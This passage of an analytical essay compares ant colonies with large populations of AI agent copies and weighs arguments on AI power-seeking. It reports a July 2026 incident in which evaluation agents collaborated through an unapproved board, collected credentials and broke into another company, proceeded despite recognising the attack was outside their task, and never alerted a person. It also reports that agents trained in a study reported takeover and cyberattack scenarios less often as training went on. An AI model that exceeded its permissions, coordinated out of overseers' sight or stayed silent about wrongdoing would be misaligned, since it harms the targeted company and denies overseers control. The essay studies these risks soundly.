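Any agent could post under any name, which also caused trouble. After one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action nobody wanted, agents began to sign important messages with a code that others could verify. By the end of July 13, at least 19 agents had signed a total of 429 messages. Signatures identified these agents roughly as scent identifies Argentine ants, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

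New habits spread unevenly. The first agent to set up a personal mailbox announced it, but nobody ever used it. Five hours later, a second agent set one up, apparently independently, and others began to leave messages. Eventually an agent that had looked at one of these mailboxes copied the idea, and its own mailbox collected 124 entries.

### Comparison with a colony

The board began much as a foraging trail does. One agent left a trace in shared surroundings, and others found it without anyone sending them there. Their replies made the board more useful, which attracted more agents. This was stigmergy in Grassé's sense. Activity on the board fell early on July 12, when a large fraction of the agents stopped running at once, probably because of some outside process. A later set of agents rediscovered the board and took up the practice of signing messages.

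The similarity is weaker from then on. Agents on the board gave reasons, bargained and appealed to fairness, which ants can't do through a scent trail. They also made and discussed plans with several steps in advance, whereas the ants in the maze experiment moved their load though none of them had a plan. The agents created new roles, such as the recruiter, within days, while an ant may change jobs as she ages or as the colony's needs change, but only among the jobs her species already has.

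The agents may have cooperated because any discovery about the grader could help all of them, and an agent that shared one gave up very little. Anthropic's three instances, which fought one another, had separate jobs. In both cases most or all of the agents were copies of one model, so identical weights alone can't explain why one group mostly cooperated and the other fought.

Sol's copies also cooperated with other models. They joined a board where most of the other agents ran on different weights, and they took part in the same projects. Nobody has run the same test with a board of many different models, so there is no way to tell how much of the group's cohesion came from the agents' similarity. Training may also have contributed, because OpenAI trains some of its models to delegate work and communicate with other agents. OpenAI believes that the unauthorized contact began as an extension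 of what the models learned in that training.

### Warning shot or unreliable software

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says it shows that capable agents can now get around technical controls, collaborate through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that no person directed. Cotra, one of the three investigators, agrees in a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence and adds that it might be the last such warning people get.

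OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to pursue access, credentials and information because these might be useful to the collective. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it had moved from its original task to working for the "swarm". An agent that gathers access without a particular use for it is seeking power in the sense used here, even if its eventual aim is to pass a test.

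The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport sees the incident differently, as a case of unreliable software that had been trained to collaborate. A reader of Cotra's essay offered the related explanation that a system trying very hard to complete a task may talk to others, hide information or influence the evaluator because this helps with the task, without having any deeper aim.

The agents' stated motives give these more modest readings some support. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the break-in during its busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent. The model labeled 97 as interested in the grader, 66 as interested more broadly in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the collective. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, most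 of the agents were still trying to pass their test, but many also wanted access that could serve other purposes.

Newport's explanation of where the behavior came from is plausible, and OpenAI's view of the training supports it. The explanation is less reassuring about what such software can do. The agents were wrong about the grader, lost work to one another's mistakes and gained nothing on their test, yet they broke into another company. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

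The agents often recognized that the break-in was outside their task. A few refused to take part, while one reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Across all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a person, and none did. Some agents treated the board as the authority to consult. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it recognized that it had no permission to attack a real company, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

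OpenAI had run the test without many of the safeguards it uses for customers. It later found that the rate at which a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

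## Whether colony evidence raises or lowers the estimate of AI power-seeking

Unlike OpenAI's agents, ants can only be indirect evidence of how AI copies behave, so learning about AI from ants requires an argument that connects the two. One such argument makes it seem less likely that a large population of copies will seek power over people and get it, and another makes it seem more likely. On a third view, ants have almost no bearing on the question, because armies, firms and states are closer comparisons.

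### The case that ants are reassuring

The reassuring argument goes like this:

1. Ants dominate many habitats, though no ant is intelligent.
2. So intelligence isn't what makes a group dominant.
3. Colonies spread without any aim of ruling other animals, so even great success needn't involve a wish for power.
4. So the prospect of more intelligent AI is little reason to expect AI that seeks power and gets it.

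*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) supports the second step with evidence from animals other than ants. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as our species. Insects have fewer than a million neurons each, yet insect species outnumber mammal species by roughly 200 to 1. The animals that survived the asteroid impact that killed off most dinosaurs tended to be small, eat a varied diet, and live in burrows or water, and paleontologists don't list intelligence among the traits that helped. Today, mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters.

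This is good evidence that a species can last a long time without intelligence. But lasting is different from having power, and a horseshoe crab cannot control what people do to its beaches. Klotz grants that humans have had more immediate ecological impact than any other species, and that how species rank depends on what one measures. He also argues that general intelligence is the only biological strategy that leads a species to endanger itself, and that even an AI with good goals would have the same problem.

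Concluding from ants that intelligence isn't what makes a group dominant also goes too far, because ants don't show how much intelligence would add. Finding out would require comparing groups that are equally well organized but differ in their members' intelligence.

Grace gives roughly this kind of evidence from people, though it concerns individuals. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 more per year than people of average intelligence, and elected representatives are only somewhat smarter than the people they represent. Even with von Neumann's help, the Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years to build the first atomic bombs. This evidence is much less relevant to a large population of AI copies than to a single machine, because adding the copies would be like adding 100,000 von Neumanns to the project.

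Unlike people, ants' insect rivals don't study a colony's methods and change their own plans in response. But ants have sometimes survived even people's efforts to wipe them out. The United States spent years in the 20th century trying to eradicate the red imported fire ant, and failed because the ants were numerous, hidden and quick to breed. The ants still gained no influence over American farms or laws. A population of AI copies might likewise be hard to get rid of without controlling anything.

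The third step, about aims, resembles an argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. They wrote that intelligence, like horns, is only a means to a goal and doesn't create a drive to dominate. In their view, animals have a survival instinct because natural selection gave them one, and AI never went through natural selection. They discuss elephants and orangutans rather than ants, and note that female Asian elephants are intelligent and live in close groups without a clear hierarchy.

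Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence alone doesn't supply a goal, but ants make this less reassuring. An invasive colony pushes out its neighbors and takes their food even though, as far as anyone knows, no ant wants to rule anything. Power-seeking can also have sources other than a survival instinct. OpenAI's agents, for example, went after credentials mostly to pass a test.

### The case that ants are alarming

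The alarming argument starts from the same insects:

1. Organization and numbers made creatures with tiny brains dominant.
2. Copies of a model can be organized and numerous too. They are also far more intelligent than ants, and their numbers can grow faster.
3. These advantages add up.
4. So a population of copies could become much more powerful than any colony.
5. So we should expect such a population to seek power.

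The first step is sound. The second assumes that copies become organized just by being numerous, whereas ants' organization evolved through over 100 million years of natural selection. An experiment by the company General Reasoning suggests that copies have to learn to organize. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) set up small artificial companies in which a chief executive agent could hire up to eight specialists. All the agents in a company ran on the same weights and shared files and a message board. Two existing models did worse in this setup than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks.

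The researchers then trained a model of their own in such companies, giving every agent credit for the group's result without measuring individual contributions. After training, a company with eight hires beat a single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, by an average of 3.6 percentage points. On a test of difficult mathematical proofs, it scored 39.0%, compared with the single agent's 23.8%.

Most of that gain came from extra computing. When a single agent could write as many tokens as a whole company, it achieved about four-fifths of the company's average gain. The company's main advantage was finishing about three times as fast. The test used one mid-sized model and at most nine agents, so larger groups may behave differently. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence that organization adds less when each member can do the whole job. Organization and intelligence partly substitute for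 each other, so their benefits don't simply add up as the third step assumes.

One well-known argument that large numbers of AIs could be dangerous doesn't rely on ants. In his 2022 Cold Takes post, Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilization using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and so about an equally large population of AIs, even if no single AI is smarter than a person. In his view, competition between AI companies wouldn't protect us if the AIs on all sides coordinated with one another. We might also get little warning, because the AIs, like people who oppose a government, could mostly behave well until they saw a chance to win together.

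Karnofsky explicitly assumes that the AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves the question of why they would do so for other posts. One reply is that his conclusion depends mostly on this assumption. To recruit allies, deceive companies and direct robots as parts of one plan, the AIs would apparently need something like a general staff to keep an accurate picture of the world and turn it into orders, and having many copies doesn't provide one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also warns that the number of copies is a poor measure of what they can do, because their coordination may be unreliable and they may share vulnerabilities.

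The events of July 2026 partly answer this doubt, because the agents carried out an attack with only a loose leader. But they also acted for days on a false belief about the grader, the kind of error a general staff should catch. Copies can evidently coordinate without much central direction, but to succeed against opponents who plan, they would also need to notice when they are wrong.

The last step, from power to power-seeking, is the weakest. Ants can be evidence of what AI copies would try to do only if the ants' disposition to expand came from something that also shapes AI.

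### Where the disposition would come from

Ant colonies expand because natural selection favored those that did, whereas an AI model becomes more common when developers and customers like what it does. Its history is closer to a farm animal's than a wild ant's. This is only partly reassuring, because developers can select only for what they notice. If gaining extra access helps a model finish its training tasks and nobody notices, training will strengthen the habit.

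The parallel with ants would become much closer if copies could spread without permission, because the copies best at spreading would become the most common. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) use a simple mathematical model to show that, if such agents work together, a large population could keep growing where a small one with equally capable members would die out.

Philosophers have looked for a reason to expect power-seeking that doesn't depend on how an agent came about. The idea, called instrumental convergence, is that power is useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

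- Power would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, whatever they are.
- Agents are likely to pursue power.
- Agents are likely to pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The first claim can therefore be true while the second and third are false.

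Thorstad also criticizes a mathematical version of the idea. In this version, an agent can either shut down, staying in one state forever, or enter a room from which it can reach several states. Each state has a value, and these values can be swapped among the states. A theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues shows that, across all possible swaps, entering the room tends to be better because more states give more chances of a high value. Thorstad objects that a real agent has one set of values, and that the swaps needn't be equally likely. He values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but his upbringing made those values far less likely than the ones he has. Training shapes an AI's values in a similar way.

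Thorstad doesn't discuss ants or groups of copies, but his objection applies to both. Ants tend to expand because selection steadily favored expansion, not because their values were accidentally swapped. Training may instead push an AI toward restraint, and we can't learn from a colony's history how well training does this.

Thorstad's evidence that training works is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an older model, whether it would give every living human a tumor to speed up cancer research, and it refused for good moral reasons. But a model's answer in a chat is weak evidence of how it will act during a long task. Many of OpenAI's agents, for example, recognized that the break-in was outside their task and went ahead anyway.

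Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of what Thorstad attacks. He shows that power, on several precise definitions, is useful for most goals. But he also shows that options can't always be ranked by how much power they give without knowing what the agent wants. For example, whether control of a port or of a television network gives an agent more power depends on what the agent would do with it. This limits what instrumental convergence can predict. The theory predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because the agent could then achieve almost any goal.

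A simple calculation shows how ability can affect disposition. Suppose that an agent cares only about completing its task. It can complete the task by ordinary means with probability *v*. If it tries to seize power instead, it succeeds with probability *p* and can then complete the task, and otherwise people stop it. Seizing power is the better choice only if

p > v

If an agent has a 90% chance of completing its task honestly (*v*), trying to seize power is worthwhile only if the chance of success (*p*) is above 90%. If *v* is 2%, even a 3% chance is enough. This fits the July 2026 case, in which most of the tasks on the board had never been solved by any model. If working together raises *p*, the attempt may be worthwhile for a large group even when it would not be for a single copy.

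The calculation leaves out scruples, the subject of Thorstad's bank example, and it also leaves out effort and time. Grace wants some good romance, and controlling the universe would in principle help her get it, but it would take so much effort that the idea is laughable. She adds that someone who mainly wants to win a timed chess game shouldn't spend the game accumulating resources. AI agents also mostly work on tasks with short horizons, although those horizons are getting longer.

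Amodei thinks AI power-seeking is possible but not inevitable. Training models to follow instructions doesn't rule it out, since models have already shown deception, blackmail and other behavior that nobody intended. But he doubts that a model pursues one narrow goal by whatever means work best, so he doesn't think the usefulness of power guarantees power-seeking. Unlike ants, models absorb many humanlike characters from their training text, and he suggests that one of these could be power-hungry, perhaps because science fiction is full of AIs that rebel.

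### Are armies, firms and states better comparisons?

On the third view, a comparison is useful to the extent that the members of the two groups are alike in relevant ways. AI copies can plan, argue, follow orders and quarrel over resources, and their possible opponents are people. Human organizations share all of these features, while ant colonies share almost none. On this view, people estimating AI power-seeking should therefore study organizations rather than ants. In a later essay on trade with ants, Grace (2023) worries that people who use ants as an analogy get the details wrong, even when their conclusion is right.

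People also draw opposite lessons from human organizations. Grace applies the usual argument for AI catastrophe to corporations, which pursue goals that differ from humanity's, can do far more than any one person, and seek power. By the same reasoning, corporations would end human control of the future, yet we generally regard them as a manageable problem. So the argument needs another premise that is true of AI and false of corporations.

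Amodei compares AI to a country that suddenly appears with 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as we do. He believes this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He points out that people have had the same worry about real countries, such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union.

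Grace suggests some reasons why corporations haven't taken over. They may not be smart enough or consistent enough in their aims, and they consist of humans, who can restrain them. A population of AI copies differs most from a corporation in the last respect. A company that plans something terrible has to rely on employees, some of whom may refuse or call the police.

Zarov and colleagues tested what agents do in such situations at several points during training. In one scenario agents could take control from humans, in another they could join a cyberattack, and in a third an engineer was asked to sign a doctored safety report. No agent took control or joined the attack, and at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign at every stage. But as training went on, agents became less likely to report the takeover or the cyberattack to a human. Reports of the doctored document dipped and then recovered.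 The researchers suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they didn't test this. If the decline is typical, companies of AI agents may lose the whistleblowers that help keep human companies in check, even while the agents still refuse to take part in wrongdoing.

Human organizations are therefore the better guide to planning, bargaining and conflict with people, but a poor guide to groups with identical members, because no firm has employed copies of one person. Insects provide some evidence about such groups. Raider ants show that even clones may need policing, and leafcutter ants show how uniformity can make a group vulnerable to disease. These cases help explain how a population of copies might hold together or fail, but they provide little evidence about how likely it is to seek power.

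### A worked update

To see how far the success of ants should move an estimate of AI power-seeking, suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that some large population of AI copies will seek power over people and gain a lot of it. This number and the others below are only for illustration.

The effect of new evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule then gives

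new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 20% means odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25.

- If ants are mildly alarming, with a ratio of 1.2, the new odds are 0.30, and the probability is 0.30 ÷ 1.30, or about 23%.
- If ants are mildly reassuring, with a ratio of 0.8, the new odds are 0.20, and the probability is 0.20 ÷ 1.20, or about 17%.

A single ratio hides the difference between ability and disposition. Suppose that the 20% came from a 50% chance that such a population will be able to gain a lot of power, multiplied by a 40% chance that, if able, enough of its members will try together. Each part can now have its own ratio:

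| Ratio for ability | Ratio for disposition | Able | Would try, if able | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 1.2 | 1 | 55% | 40% | 22% |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 55% | 35% | 19% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 44% | 40% | 18% |

The second row fits the evidence best. Ants make it somewhat more plausible that organization is a strong source of power for many kinds of members, including AI copies. Suppose this general claim has a 70% chance of being true if AI populations will be able to gain power, and a 40% chance if they won't. Suppose also that ants had a 90% chance of becoming dominant if the claim is true and 50% if it is false, since they could have succeeded for other reasons, such as their small size. The likelihood ratio for ability is then

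(0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.78 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 1.2

The likelihood ratio stays close to 1 because ants might well have succeeded whether or not the general claim is true, and because that claim is only loosely related to AI.

Colony evidence has no similar link to AI models' disposition to seek power. Natural selection would have made ant colonies expand whether or not training makes AI models power-hungry, so the evidence is about equally likely in both cases and the likelihood ratio is about 1. Tarsney's point could raise the ratio slightly, since a group that expects to win has more reason to try, but colonies' competition with other insects is weak evidence about a group's chances against people.

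The right ratio also depends on what a person believed before. Someone who already thought that humans owe their position to coordination would have expected well-organized ants to do well, and so learns almost nothing from their success. Someone who thought that only individual brainpower brings dominance has lost one reason to fear AI and gained another, and the two may roughly cancel out. Anyone who considered ants when settling on 20% has already included this evidence in the estimate.

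Direct evidence can change the estimate much more. Someone who judged the events of July 2026 to be three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false would raise their estimate from 20% to 43%. The estimate might barely change for someone who, like Newport, attributes the events to unreliable software.
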